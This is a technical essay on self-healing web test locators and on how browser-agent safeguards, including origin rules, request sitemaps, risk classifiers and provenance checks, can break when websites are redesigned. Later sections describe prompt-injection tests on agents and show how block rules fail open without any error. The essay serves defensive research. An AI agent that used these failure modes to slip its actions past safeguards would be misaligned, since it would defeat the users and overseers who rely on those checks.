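When the vote picks the wrong element, step 4 also rewrites the stored locators to match it. The tool rewrote 914 locators, and 66 of the new ones (7%) pointed to the wrong element. Seven of those had been correct before the tool changed them. In the next release, these locators would point to the same wrong element, so the vote would probably pick it again.

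All 675 elements existed in both releases, so the experiment doesn't show what the vote does when a developer has removed an element.

### Scoring every element on the page

Similo can find an element even if every locator for it has broken. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, introduced it as a way to use several weak clues together. While the script still works, Similo records 14 properties of the element it needs. After a change, it compares them with the same properties of every element on the new page and returns the element with the highest score:

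```
score(T, C) = Σ wᵢ × similarity(Tᵢ, Cᵢ)
```

Here *T* is the target as Similo recorded it, *C* is a candidate on the new page, and *wᵢ* is the weight of property *i*. The similarity is between 0 and 1. For a tag or an ID, it is 1 if the two values are identical and 0 otherwise. For class names and paths, Similo uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Renaming the class `buy-button` to `buy-btn` changes three of its ten characters, so the similarity is 0.7.

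*Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) lists the original weights. The tag, name, ID, visible text and nearby text each have a weight of 1.5. The other nine properties, including the class, link address, XPath, position and size, each have a weight of 0.5. A perfect match therefore scores 12.

Similo can use clues that voting can't, such as a class shared by ten buttons. A locator based on that class matches all ten, so its vote isn't counted. Similo adds a little to each button's score for the class and uses other properties to tell the buttons apart.

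Nass and colleagues tested Similo on 598 elements from 40 of the most popular websites. Similo missed 72 (12%), and the multi-locator missed 146 (24%). The comparison favoured the multi-locator, because they used its most generous version, which counts as correct whenever any one of its locators finds the element. By the same measure, the multi-locator had missed only 7% of the elements in Leotta and colleagues' six applications. The popular websites were evidently a harder test, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

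### Searching for a picture of the element

An element can keep its appearance when its HTML changes, as the AddressBook login button did. VISTA, a tool by Stocco and colleagues, therefore searches the screen for a picture of it. While a test still passes, VISTA saves a screenshot at each step and an image of the element the step uses. On the new version, it checks each step before running it:

1. The test's own locator searches the DOM.
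2. If the locator finds nothing, VISTA looks for the saved image on the new page.
3. If the image isn't there either, VISTA explores pages one step away, for up to two minutes. If it finds the image, it proposes an extra step that leads there. Otherwise it proposes deleting the step.
4. If the locator does find an element, VISTA compares that element with the image. If they differ, it proposes the element that matches the image.
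5. The tester accepts the proposal, rejects it or enters another repair, and the test continues.

Step 4 lets VISTA detect wrong matches, which a tool that waits for an error would miss.

To find elements that have moved or changed size, VISTA picks out distinctive points in the saved image, such as the corners of a text field or the edges of letters, and looks for the same points on the new page. If it finds at least 70% of them, it searches that region for the best match, then queries the browser for the DOM element at that spot.

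Stocco and colleagues tested VISTA on the 733 breakages they had collected and manually checked the first repair it proposed for each. They compared it with WATER, an older method that uses only the DOM. They reimplemented WATER's repair rules in their own program, so its results may differ from the original tool's.

| Type of breakage | Breakages | Repaired by WATER | Repaired by VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
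| Nothing found, element still on the page | 649 | 406 | 542 |
| Nothing found, element on a neighbouring page | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| Nothing found, element removed | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong match | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 733 | 420 (57%) | 592 (81%) |

When an element has been removed, the correct repair is to delete the step. In the seven cases where the tools failed to do so, both proposed a different element instead. The sample is small, but the tools made a wrong proposal for one removed element in three, a far higher error rate than in tests that include only surviving elements.

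VISTA fails when an element's appearance changes, for instance when a developer replaces a button with an icon. In one application, the element had moved into a menu that opens only on hover, and VISTA's exploration didn't open such menus. When a search fails, VISTA suggests deleting the step, so a tester who accepted the suggestion would lose part of the test. Recording the images also increased the total running time of the four test suites from about 18 minutes to 55 minutes.

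### What the 98.8% measures

HybridSimilo, which Kluge and Stocco built from Similo and a variant called VON Similo, has the highest published figure here. A visible button often consists of several elements, such as a `button`, an icon and a piece of text, that cover almost the same area. VON Similo compares such groups instead of single elements, so it may recognise a button by its icon even if the button's own attributes have changed. However, it gives all the elements in a group the same score, so it may return the text instead of the button. A click still works in that case, but a script that needs to type into a text field can't do so if it gets the field's label instead. HybridSimilo therefore uses VON Similo to choose ten candidates and Similo to pick one of them.

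For the benchmark, Kluge and Stocco took homepages of 30 popular web applications from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They used 16 versions of each, four months apart, from September 2018 to September 2023. Over three months, they traced 933 elements by hand from version to version, which gave them 10,376 pairs of an element and its later counterpart. In 2,012 of these pairs (19%), neither the ID nor either of two kinds of XPath still worked. HybridSimilo found the exact element in 1,988 of the 2,012 (98.8%).

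A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far, had tuned HybridSimilo's weights on the same benchmark. The next table gives the share of elements with broken locators that each method found exactly when the tuning data and the test data differed.

| Test data | Elements with broken locators | Original Similo | HybridSimilo tuned on the new benchmark | HybridSimilo tuned on older data |
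|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, versions 4 months apart | 2,012 | 95.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Original Similo benchmark, versions 12 to 60 months apart | 510 | 79.6% | 83.1% | 86.8% |

The older tuning data is almost the same as the original Similo benchmark, so the best result in both rows comes from a version that was effectively tuned on the test data. The fairer figures are 96.4% after four months and 83.1% after a year or more. Most of the success at four months comes from the original Similo. Kluge and Stocco also found that a tuned Similo did about as well as HybridSimilo on the new benchmark, so combining the two methods helped mainly over longer intervals.

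The benchmark is probably easier than real scripts in other respects. Homepages consist mostly of links, images and menus, while tests and bots often use forms and tables. Every pair also includes a surviving counterpart, so the benchmark never tests a healer on an element that has been removed. The 10,376 pairs provide less evidence than 10,376 different elements would, because the same 933 elements recur in version after version.

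The benchmark gives a second estimate of how quickly locators break. If 19% of elements lose all three basic locators in four months, the rate is about 5% a month, well above the 1.9% derived earlier from Zhang and colleagues' tests. The rates may differ partly because those tests could also use names and link text, and because popular homepages probably change more often than the pages behind them.

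Kluge and Stocco estimate that healing could cut a medium-sized organisation's yearly repair bill from $1.2–8.6 million to $13,000–86,450. The estimates without healing are far too high. They assume that 19% to 26% of 5,000 locators break at every weekly release, but the 19% comes from Kluge and Stocco's benchmark, where versions are four months apart. They also assume that repairing each locator takes as long as Leotta's group, by Kluge and Stocco's own account, needed to repair a whole release.

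The estimate of the remaining cost assumes that a developer repairs by hand the one locator in a hundred that Similo gets wrong. But Similo always returns an element, even when it has the wrong one, so the developer first has to find out which locator is wrong.

### How a healer picks the wrong button

Kluge and Stocco found an example on the homepage of Zoom, the video-call service. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the "Join" button changed from a link to a `button` element. The "Sign Up Free" button was still a link and had a similar shape and position, so Similo selected it instead.

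The mistake can be more serious when the two buttons do opposite things. Suppose a bot cancels duplicate orders in a company's purchasing system, and finds the button by the ID `cancel`. In a new version, the developers put a "Confirm order" button in its place and move "Cancel order" into a menu:

```html
<!-- Old version -->
<button id="cancel" class="order-action">Cancel order</button>

<!-- New version -->
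<button id="confirm" class="order-action">Confirm order</button>
<a id="menu-cancel" class="menu-item">Cancel order</a>
```

The bot's locator finds nothing, so the healer compares the candidates with the old button. To keep the arithmetic simple, it weights five attributes equally and scores text similarity as the share of the old label's words that appear in the new label.

| Attribute | "Confirm order" button | "Cancel order" in the menu |
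|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1 | 0 |
| Class | 1 | 0 |
| Position | 1 | 0 |
| ID | 0 | 0 |
| Text | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The healer picks "Confirm order" by a wide margin, and the bot confirms the duplicate orders it should have cancelled. Every click works, so the bot reports success. If the healer also saves the new button's properties, "Confirm order" will be a perfect match on the next run.

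Similo's own weights for these five attributes would not prevent this, because they give the "Confirm order" button a score of about 3.4 and the "Cancel order" menu item 1.5. With the other weights equal to 1, the menu item would win only if the text had a weight above 6, because a text weight of *w* gives the button 3 + 0.5*w* and the menu item *w*. A healer with that weight would do badly whenever developers rewrite labels.

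### Refusing to heal

A healer can also reject every candidate if none is good enough, usually by applying a threshold. It divides each score by the highest possible score and accepts the best candidate only if the result is above the threshold. In the example, "Confirm order" scores 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7, so a healer with a threshold of 0.6 would wrongly accept it, and a threshold of 0.8 would stop the bot. But the 0.8 threshold would also reject a correct candidate whose ID and class had changed, because it would score only 0.6.

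Tuning the threshold to separate matching pairs from random ones gives a much lower value. In the experiments that Kluge and Stocco repeated, the best threshold was 0.28 for Similo and 0.4 for VON Similo. VON Similo then correctly rejected 97% of the non-matching pairs, but at that rate about 24 of the 799 wrong elements on an 800-element page would still pass. A threshold that low is therefore of little use for detecting that the right element is missing, because some other element will usually pass.

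Requiring a clear lead over the second-best candidate helps when two elements look alike, such as identical buttons in neighbouring rows, but not with the cancelled orders, where the wrong button leads by 2.5 points.

A different rule would require certain attributes to stay the same. If the healer accepted only elements labelled "Cancel order", it would reject "Confirm order" and find the menu item. This rule would stop the script when a shop renames "Place order" to "Buy now", but the script would have stopped there without a healer too. A team could apply the rule only to buttons that pay, delete, send or approve something.

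The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a repair is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, and *C* the cost if it is wrong. On average, healing is worthwhile when:

```
p × S > (1 − p) × C,   which means   p > C / (C + S)
```

Suppose a correct repair saves a tester half an hour and a wrong one causes two hours of debugging. Self-healing then saves time overall if more than 80% of repairs are correct. If a correct repair saves a bot's owner $30 and a wrong one confirms a duplicate $600 order, more than 95% must be correct. HybridSimilo's 83.1% on widely spaced versions would be just above the test's threshold but far below the bot's.

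To use this formula for individual repairs, a team has to know how often repairs with a given score are correct. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the repair is correct, so the team has to check a good number of past repairs to find the actual rate, and probably has to do so again for a different kind of application.

### Repairs by language models

A similarity score doesn't measure what a button is for. A language model can use the wording of the page and the script, so in the purchasing example it would probably identify "Confirm order" as the opposite of what the bot is meant to do.

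*Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (2023) combined the two approaches. VON Similo chose the ten best candidates, and GPT-4 picked the best match using their properties and the target's. According to Kluge and Stocco, the combination found 95.0% of the elements on its benchmark, slightly fewer than the 95.5% that HybridSimilo found without a language model. Both figures include matches to elements that only overlap the right one. Kluge and Stocco didn't repeat the GPT-4 experiment because the 2023 paper doesn't specify the model's version or settings.

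Zhang and colleagues gave a language model more freedom. After their repaired tests had broken again, they asked o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, to repair the 98 failures. For each test it received:

- the code of the test, including the earlier repair
- the error messages
- the line that had failed
- a screenshot with the page's elements boxed and numbered
- a list of those elements

It could propose up to five changes to the code. Unlike Similo and VISTA, it had no record of the old page, so it had to work out the intended element from the code. That is easy if the old ID was `search-button` and harder if it was a string of random characters.

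| Cause of the failure | Tests | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental change to the interface | 50 | 46 |
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 24 | 19 |
| Steps no longer match the site's workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Test data out of date | 5 | 5 |
| Other causes | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 80 |

Zhang and colleagues report a total of 81, or 82.7%, but their counts by cause add up to 80, a negligible difference. The ten workflow repairs are the most interesting result, because those tests needed different steps, which a healer that only replaces locators can't supply. The seven failures that o3 couldn't repair included problems with timing, pop-ups and duplicate elements.

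A repair counted as successful if any of the five proposals got the test past the step that had failed. A click on the wrong button also gets past the step, so some of the 81 tests may now use an element that their author did not intend. The rest of the test didn't have to pass, although a later step might have revealed the mistake. The study's own manual repairs had to make the whole test pass.

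Allowing five attempts also raises the success rate. If each proposal independently had a 30% chance of working, at least one of five would work 83% of the time. The proposals for one test are probably similar, so the first probably works more than 30% of the time, but the total of 81 doesn't show how often. A tester can try all five on a test site and keep the one that works, but a bot that tried five different buttons in a live purchasing system could do damage with each attempt.

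Models have improved since then, and a newer one would probably repair more of the 98 tests. But a higher figure under the same criterion would not show how many repairs used the right element. Finding out would require comparing each chosen element with the intended one, as Stocco and colleagues did for VISTA.

### Who checks the repair

Kluge and Stocco have published a Java library that adds Similo to existing Selenium tests. The library stores each element's properties in a database while the original locator works, and uses Similo when the locator fails. If Similo finds a replacement, the library updates the stored properties and lets the test continue. It can warn developers when the winning score is low, which helps with doubtful repairs but not with a wrong match that scores high, such as "Confirm order". The library also acts only when a locator finds nothing, so a locator that has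 begun to match the wrong element never triggers it.

*Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes an open-source tool that involves people even less. The tool keeps one file of locators for a website. When a locator fails, the tool deletes it, tries up to ten kinds of locator in a fixed order, from the element's role and name to its visible text, and saves the first that matches. Nobody approves the new locator before the test uses it. If nothing matches, the test fails and the tool saves a screenshot.

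Some of the ten kinds accept partial matches, such as any element whose class contains the word "product", so they could easily match a neighbouring element instead. Joseph tested the healing on one deliberately broken locator in a demonstration shop. The tool replaced it in under a second, which shows that the mechanism runs, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it picks the wrong element.

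Joseph's main argument for the tool is cost. Joseph estimates that using a language model to find every element would cost $1,350 to $2,160 a month for 300 tests run daily, or 15 to 24 cents per test run. But a team could use the model only when a locator breaks. At 0.28 breaks per test per month, the high rate derived earlier for long tests on popular sites, 300 tests would need 84 repairs a month. Even if each repair cost as much as a whole test run, they would cost $13 to $20 a month in total.

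Human review also takes much less time than manual repair. If a tester needs a minute to compare the old and new elements side by side, 84 reviews take 1.4 hours a month. Repairing the same 84 tests by hand, at half an hour each, would take 42 hours. VISTA prompts the tester to approve every repair. With a healer that is right 96.4% of the time, about 81 of the 84 proposals would be correct, so testers may come to approve them out of habit, as people do with needless confirmation requests.

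Review also helps keep automated repairs from hiding real faults. Nass and colleagues point out that a test should tolerate small changes to a page but still fail when something needs investigation. If a developer deletes the "Apply coupon" button by accident, the test should report that the button is missing. A healer that clicks "Apply gift card" instead may hide the fault, at least until a later step fails.

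A person can review a test's repaired locator after the run, because a wrong click in a test system does little harm. An unattended bot needs approval before it clicks, and at night there may be nobody to give it. The bot could put the case in its exception queue with the proposed element attached and continue with work that doesn't need the missing button. An employee could then approve the repair in the morning and release all the waiting cases at once.

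## What agent safeguards read from the interface

A safeguard for an AI agent has to make a decision much like a self-healing test tool's. When the agent proposes a click, the safeguard must identify whether it would open a menu, place an order or delete a record. Different safeguards read different parts of the page to do this, and the parts they read largely determine which redesigns will disrupt them.

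| What the safeguard reads | Example | A change that would disturb it | A change that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page address or origin | Permission to act on one website | Checkout moves to another host name | New layout, labels or IDs |
| Request to the website's server | Rule for the "place order" request | Server takes orders at a new address | New layout, labels or IDs |
| Named element or displayed value | Spending cap that reads the order total | New ID, or an extra line above the total | New label on the order button |
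| Button's label and surroundings | Classifier that rates the risk of a click | Order button now reads "Continue" | New ID or class name |
| Page structure and origin of its content | Rule against clicking other companies' content | Site loads its own buttons from a new domain | New wording or colours |

Many safeguards combine several of these.

### Addresses and origins

Browsers give every page an origin, which consists of the scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), the host name and the port number. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, a safeguard that uses origins to keep an agent from carrying private data from one website to another. SOPGuard records the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent is about to type some of that data into a page, SOPGuard compares the data's origin with the page's and, if they differ, checks with the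 user first. It stopped every unauthorised transfer in the researchers' own benchmark and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

A redesign can move every button on a page without changing the page's origin. But the origin changes if the site switches from HTTP to HTTPS, drops the `www` from its host name or uses another port. If a shop moved its checkout from `www.shop.example` to `pay.shop.example`, customers would hardly notice, but SOPGuard would start asking for permission whenever the agent copied a delivery address from the account page to the checkout.

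Origins are also too coarse for many rules. The page that shows the basket and the page that places the order usually share an origin, so permission granted by origin covers both. A rule could treat any address under `/checkout/` as sensitive, but then it would depend on the shop keeping that path.

### What the companies say their products check

Google says that a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vets the actions of the agent in its Chrome browser. Chrome also limits the agent to origins relevant to the task and asks the user to confirm critical steps. Google Cloud says that the critic analyses only the metadata of a proposed action to check that the action fits the user's goal. This keeps the critic away from the page's text, which might contain instructions meant to mislead it. 9to5Google reports that control returns to the user if the critic keeps rejecting the agent's plans.

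Metadata about a click has to identify the button somehow, so the critic probably still depends on something the website chose, such as an address or a label. The limits on origins don't have this problem, but Meng and colleagues consider them coarse because they only separate sites the agent may read from sites it may also act on. *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails*, a news summary, lists purchases and access to banking and medical sites among the actions that need approval. Chrome can probably recognise a bank from its address, but to recognise a purchase it has to know what a particular button does.

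Anthropic has moved from asking users to approve actions towards automatic checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that in the pilot of Anthropic's browser agent, users could grant or revoke access to each site, and the agent asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. It also reports Anthropic's statement that its protections had cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. By August 2026, Claude in Chrome offered a mode in which the agent acts without approval and a safety classifier checks each action first (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, these checks compare the intended action with the user's request.

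Some of Anthropic's controls are plain lists of sites. Anthropic says company administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites or block particular ones, and that on some websites the agent needs approval for every action. Users can also choose "Skip all approvals", but Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* warns that the agent then doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

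Anthropic recommends the product for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals that have no other connection to Claude. Companies use RPA bots for the same kind of software, which is less likely than a popular online shop to appear in a classifier's training data.

Prompt injection happens when an agent mistakes text on a page for instructions. OpenAI, which makes the Atlas browser, said in December 2025 that this problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Iqbal). That is a reason to put some checks outside the model, where the page's text can't influence them.

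### Rules for requests

ceLLMate, the browser extension from Meng and colleagues, applies its rules to requests instead of clicks. They call its list of what each request means an agent sitemap. Three entries for Amazon look roughly like this, where an asterisk stands for any text:

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html*` | View the cart |
| `POST /cart*` | Change the cart |
| `POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | Place the order |

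A `GET` request normally fetches something, and a `POST` request sends data to the server. The sitemap goes with a set of ready-made rules, each of which allows an action, denies it or allows it under a condition. For a task such as buying a coffee maker on Amazon for at most 50 dollars, ceLLMate works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and picks the fewest rules that would permit it. It also fills in the limit of 50 dollars.
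2. The user sees the chosen rules and confirms or corrects them.
3. The extension looks up each request in the sitemap and applies the matching rule.

The model sees no web page when it chooses the rules in the first step, so nothing on a page can change its choice. Meng and colleagues tested this step on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. The models picked the right rules 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task. On 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, the three models got both the rules and the value right for 26, 27 and 31. In one mistake, the task was to put a sofa under $300 on a wish list, but the model chose a price limit for the shopping cart. A price limit can therefore be wrong from the start, and only the user's confirmation protects against that.

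Even with a correct cap of 50 dollars per order, an agent could place two orders of 49 dollars, so ceLLMate can also count orders. The agent might also change a quantity and place the order before the page updates the total, which is the same kind of race that makes browser tests flaky. To prevent this, a small program between the agent and the browser slows down rapid actions.

The sitemap needs fewer repairs after a redesign than a locator would, since a new "Place order" button normally sends the same request as the old one. But a site can change its requests without altering anything a visitor sees. Meng and colleagues say that the sitemap must be updated when a site adds or changes a request address, or changes the data that a request carries. The entry for Amazon's order total still depends on the checkout page through its selector. If a site started sending orders over a WebSocket,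 a connection that stays open for live updates, ceLLMate couldn't check them, because the extension doesn't interpret that traffic.

To test the method, the researchers wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 actions on GitLab, an open-source platform for software projects, working from the code that links each request to its function. They estimate that this would take a site's own developers about as much effort as documenting an API. They then gave the agent permission to read and write comments on GitLab issues, and ran 12 scripts that attempted other actions, such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This shows that the rules work while the sitemap is accurate, but the researchers did not test an outdated one.

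### A classifier for risky clicks

Nobody can write rules for every website, so another approach is to train a model to judge each action from the page. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites for this purpose. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for everything that would change something, and gave each action one of three levels:

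- **Safe** actions have no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- **Low-risk** actions have small, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to the cart.
- **High-risk** actions are hard to reverse or affect other people, money or legal matters. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

The classifier receives the proposed action and the page, which is either a screenshot with a box around the button or the accessibility tree and the button's HTML, depending on the version. The user chooses the level at which the agent must stop. When it stops, the user can approve, reject or change the action.

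The best classifier was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, which Zheng and colleagues trained on part of their data. They tested it on actions it had not seen, mostly from websites that were not in the training data.

| Test | Actions | Correct level | High-risk actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that were in training | 495 | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New websites of a familiar kind | 650 | 87.8% | 90.2% |
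| New websites with few visitors | 143 | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| New kinds of website (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 75.2% | 66.8% |

The classifier missed about one high-risk action in ten on new websites of a familiar kind, and one in three on new kinds of website. Zheng and colleagues consider even one in twenty intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved. The last column slightly overstates the missed warnings, because it counts a high-risk action as missed if the classifier called it low-risk, even though a user who had asked to approve both levels would still have been warned.

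The model's performance came mostly from training. Before training, it recognised only 21% of the high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind, and OpenAI's much larger o3 recognised about half. These figures are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better without special training.

The study tested new websites, not redesigned ones, but its results give some idea of what a redesign would do. The classifier recognised high-risk actions at least as well on new sites of a familiar kind as on sites in its training data, which suggests it had not simply memorised those sites. A single shop's new checkout page would therefore probably not cause many more errors. The classifier did worse on social and entertainment sites, which is more worrying because all sites could gradually become unfamiliar if web design drifts away from the pages in the training data.

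The errors also show how much the classifier depends on wording. It rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk although, as Zheng and colleagues point out, such a button doesn't necessarily submit an order. On a passport application, it rated intermediate steps as high-risk when only the final submission mattered. A shop could cause the opposite error by labelling the button that places the order "Continue", which would suggest a harmless step to anyone who didn't know the site.

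### Who made the button and what it can do

INTACT, Iqbal's own system, decides what an agent may do based on each element's provenance (who created or changed it) and capabilities (what a visitor could do with it), rather than its wording.

A browser doesn't normally record where each element on a page came from in enough detail. If a shop's page loads an advertiser's script and that script adds a "Buy now" button, the browser treats the button as part of the shop's page. INTACT therefore starts a small program before the page's own scripts run. The program intercepts the functions that create or change elements and records which script called them. Iqbal applied this to the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. Other companies were responsible for 10% of the elements on an average page according to the browser's method, and 22.7% according to INTACT. Across all the pages, the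 browser's method missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed.

INTACT determines which actions an element supports from the HTML standard and web accessibility rules. It has 76 rules based on an element's tag and attributes, and 14 more that take its surroundings into account. For example, a visitor can click text inside a link but not a standalone heading, and can't use a disabled button. When the agent proposes a step, ordinary code checks that the element supports it, and asks for the user's approval first if the element came from another company. The language model processes each element without the text of the others, so text in an advertisement can't make it click the shop's order button.

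Unlike ceLLMate, INTACT needs nothing from a site's owner. Iqbal argues that owners couldn't supply accurate labels because other companies' scripts add elements while the page loads. In an alternative, Untrusted Content Masking, the owner or a language model marks the regions that hold outside content. According to Iqbal, one wrong label raised the success rate of attacks on this defense from 0% to 6%.

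Iqbal compared INTACT with an ordinary planner, which reads the whole page at once, on 1,091 real pages containing planted instructions. To simulate the worst case, the model was told to obey these instructions. The ordinary planner followed them on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, they affected the plan on 12.8% of the pages, where they could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

The protection makes planning slower and somewhat less reliable. A typical task took 83 seconds to plan instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut this to about 12 seconds. On 3.7% of tasks, a language model judged that only the ordinary planner had chosen suitable elements. This figure is rough because nobody carried out the plans.

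On the same 1,091 pages without the planted instructions, INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 tasks. Most of these requests concerned cookie notices or embedded services, such as video players, supplied by other companies. But in 22 tasks, INTACT would have treated the site's own files as another company's because they loaded from a second domain. A site that moved its files to such a domain would trigger needless requests even if its pages looked the same.

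Other changes behind the scenes could also disturb INTACT:

- If developers rebuild a button as a custom element, whose behaviour comes entirely from a script, INTACT lets the agent click it only if the page declares it to be a button. Playwright's role locators depend on the same declaration.
- If an insurance comparison site stops running each insurer's script and copies the insurers' text into the page with its own, INTACT counts that text as the site's. Iqbal describes a way to prevent this but has not built it.
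- INTACT doesn't yet record who created elements inside shadow DOM, so a site that moved its forms there would hide their origin.

INTACT also can't replace a spending cap. It can detect that a button sends a request, but Iqbal leaves it to a separate safeguard to determine whether that request is a purchase. On a shop's own page, the order button belongs to the shop and supports a click, so INTACT would let the agent press it at any price.

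### Models that read meaning

The history of broken scripts may be a poor guide to safeguards that use language models. A test that searches for "Place order" fails when the button is relabeled "Buy now", but a language model can recognize that the two labels mean the same thing. UFO² makes this argument for agents over RPA bots, and WebGuard's results on new websites partly support it for safeguards.

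*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested how well agents perform when a website's interface changes. The study used an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. Version 1 imitates the early web, version 5 has the pop-ups and icons of a current site, and version 6 is a plain, minimal design. The content and the 231 goals stay the same in every version, so any difference in success comes from the interface. People completed 97.1% of the goals in all six.

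The agents used small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Some received the page as HTML, and others as a screenshot with the elements marked. The table shows the success rates of two models, without special training, on the versions where each did worst and best.

| Model | Input | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | HTML | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 21.4% |
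| Gemma-3 12B | HTML | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Marked screenshot | 7.4% | 14.8% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to changes in a site, probably because its appearance changes more than its underlying code. The evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma's results varied by about seven points with either kind of input.

Training on a single version made agents that read text brittle too. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, which received the accessibility tree:

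| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The model trained only on version 1 improved very little on that version and did about half as well as the untrained model on versions 5 and 6. Training on five versions improved results on every version, including version 6, which the model had not seen. So a model can learn to depend on one design, much as a locator does, and varied training data can largely prevent this.

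Ishmam and Marino measured whether agents finished their tasks and did not test any safeguard, so their results bear on safeguards only indirectly. An agent needs many correct steps to finish a task, while a safeguard makes one judgment at a time. If a task takes ten independent steps, a fall in success from 23.0% to 9.7% means that the chance of getting each step right fell from about 86% to 79%. For a safeguard, that smaller drop would still mean about 50% more mistakes. The versions also span decades of web design, so they differ far more than two successive releases of a site usually do, and larger models would probably cope better.

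Like the more vulnerable agents, WebGuard's classifier is a small model that works from screenshots. But its training data covered more than a hundred websites, which is closer to training on five versions than on one. That may explain why it did well on new sites of a familiar kind. Neither study tested a safeguard as the site it guarded was redesigned, so how quickly such a classifier would decline is unknown.

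Most safeguards also rely only partly on a model's understanding. In ceLLMate, a language model picks the spending rule, but a CSS selector supplies the total. Anthropic's classifier works alongside lists of approved sites. Selectors and site lists go out of date just as a script's locators do, however well the model understands the page.

A designer could also let a model read the total. An extra line for gift wrap would mislead the selector but not the model. But suppose the shop starts offering payment in instalments, and the page shows both "Due today: $15" and "Order total: $60". A model looking for the amount the agent is about to spend could reasonably choose either. If it chooses $15, a $50 cap lets the order through, and the safeguard reports no error because it found a number.

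## How a safeguard fails when the page changes

A browser test can't continue without its button, so a changed ID usually stops it. Many safeguards act only when they recognise something, so they need nothing from the page on an ordinary day. Take a rule that keeps an agent from deleting the user's account:

```javascript
if (button.id === "delete-account") {
  blockClick();
}
```

If the site's developers rename the ID to `close-account`, the condition is false and the click goes ahead. The agent works as before, because it never needed this rule to do its job. The rule fails open, meaning that it lets the action through when it breaks. A safeguard that fails closed stops the action when it breaks.

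Researchers could count broken tests because nearly all of them stopped with an error. A rule like this one gives no error when it fails, so the record of broken scripts understates the danger for such rules.

A few browser tests, those that check that something is absent, share this weakness. Suppose a test passes as long as the page contains no element with the class `error-message`. If a developer renames the class, the test passes even when the page is full of errors. Timing can have the same effect. Bahmutov, a developer who writes about testing with Cypress, gives the example of a test that checks that a page hides its loading message. The test passed before the page had requested any data, because the loading message had not appeared yet. The Cypress documentation discusses "false passing tests" in its section on checks of this kind. A tester can avoid the problem by making the test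 find the element before checking that it has gone. A block rule has no such step, because the forbidden button may not appear for months.

### Open or closed

The direction of a failure depends on the kind of safeguard and on whether it finds nothing or finds the wrong thing.

| Safeguard | Example | Nothing matches | Wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rule | Stop clicks on "Delete account" | Fails open: the click goes through | Fails open for the dangerous button, and blocks a harmless one |
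| Allowlist | Permit clicks only on "Add to cart" | Fails closed: the agent can't add anything | Fails open: the agent may click a different button |
| Value check | Permit orders of at most $50 | Depends on the code | Depends on the number, but a cap usually fails open |
| Risk classifier | Ask the user before a high-risk click | Usually fails open, because nothing suggests a risk | Open if it rates a risky click as safe, closed if it rates a safe click as risky |

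In the browser tests that Stocco and colleagues followed, about 95% of locator breakages happened because the locator found no matching element. If safeguards break in similar proportions, an allowlist would fail closed in about 95% of breakages, while a block rule with the same locator would fail open in all of them.

The classifier fits the table less well because it doesn't search for a particular element. WebGuard's classifier must assign one of three risk levels to every action, with no option for an unrecognised button. If a site replaces the words "Delete account" with a picture of a bin, the classifier still rates the action using whatever other input it receives. Its errors would also tend to build up gradually as pages change, instead of starting on the day of a release.

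There is no well-known case of a page change disabling a deployed agent safeguard. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since these products are new and such a failure leaves no error message. The nearest documented case concerns ad blockers, which work as block rules, hiding whatever matches a list of patterns and letting the rest appear. Fortune (2016) reported that in August 2016 Facebook changed how it encoded the ads on its website, apparently so that blockers could no longer identify them. Within days, the open-source community behind EasyList, a filter list used by Adblock Plus and other blockers, had updated the list to recognise the ads again.

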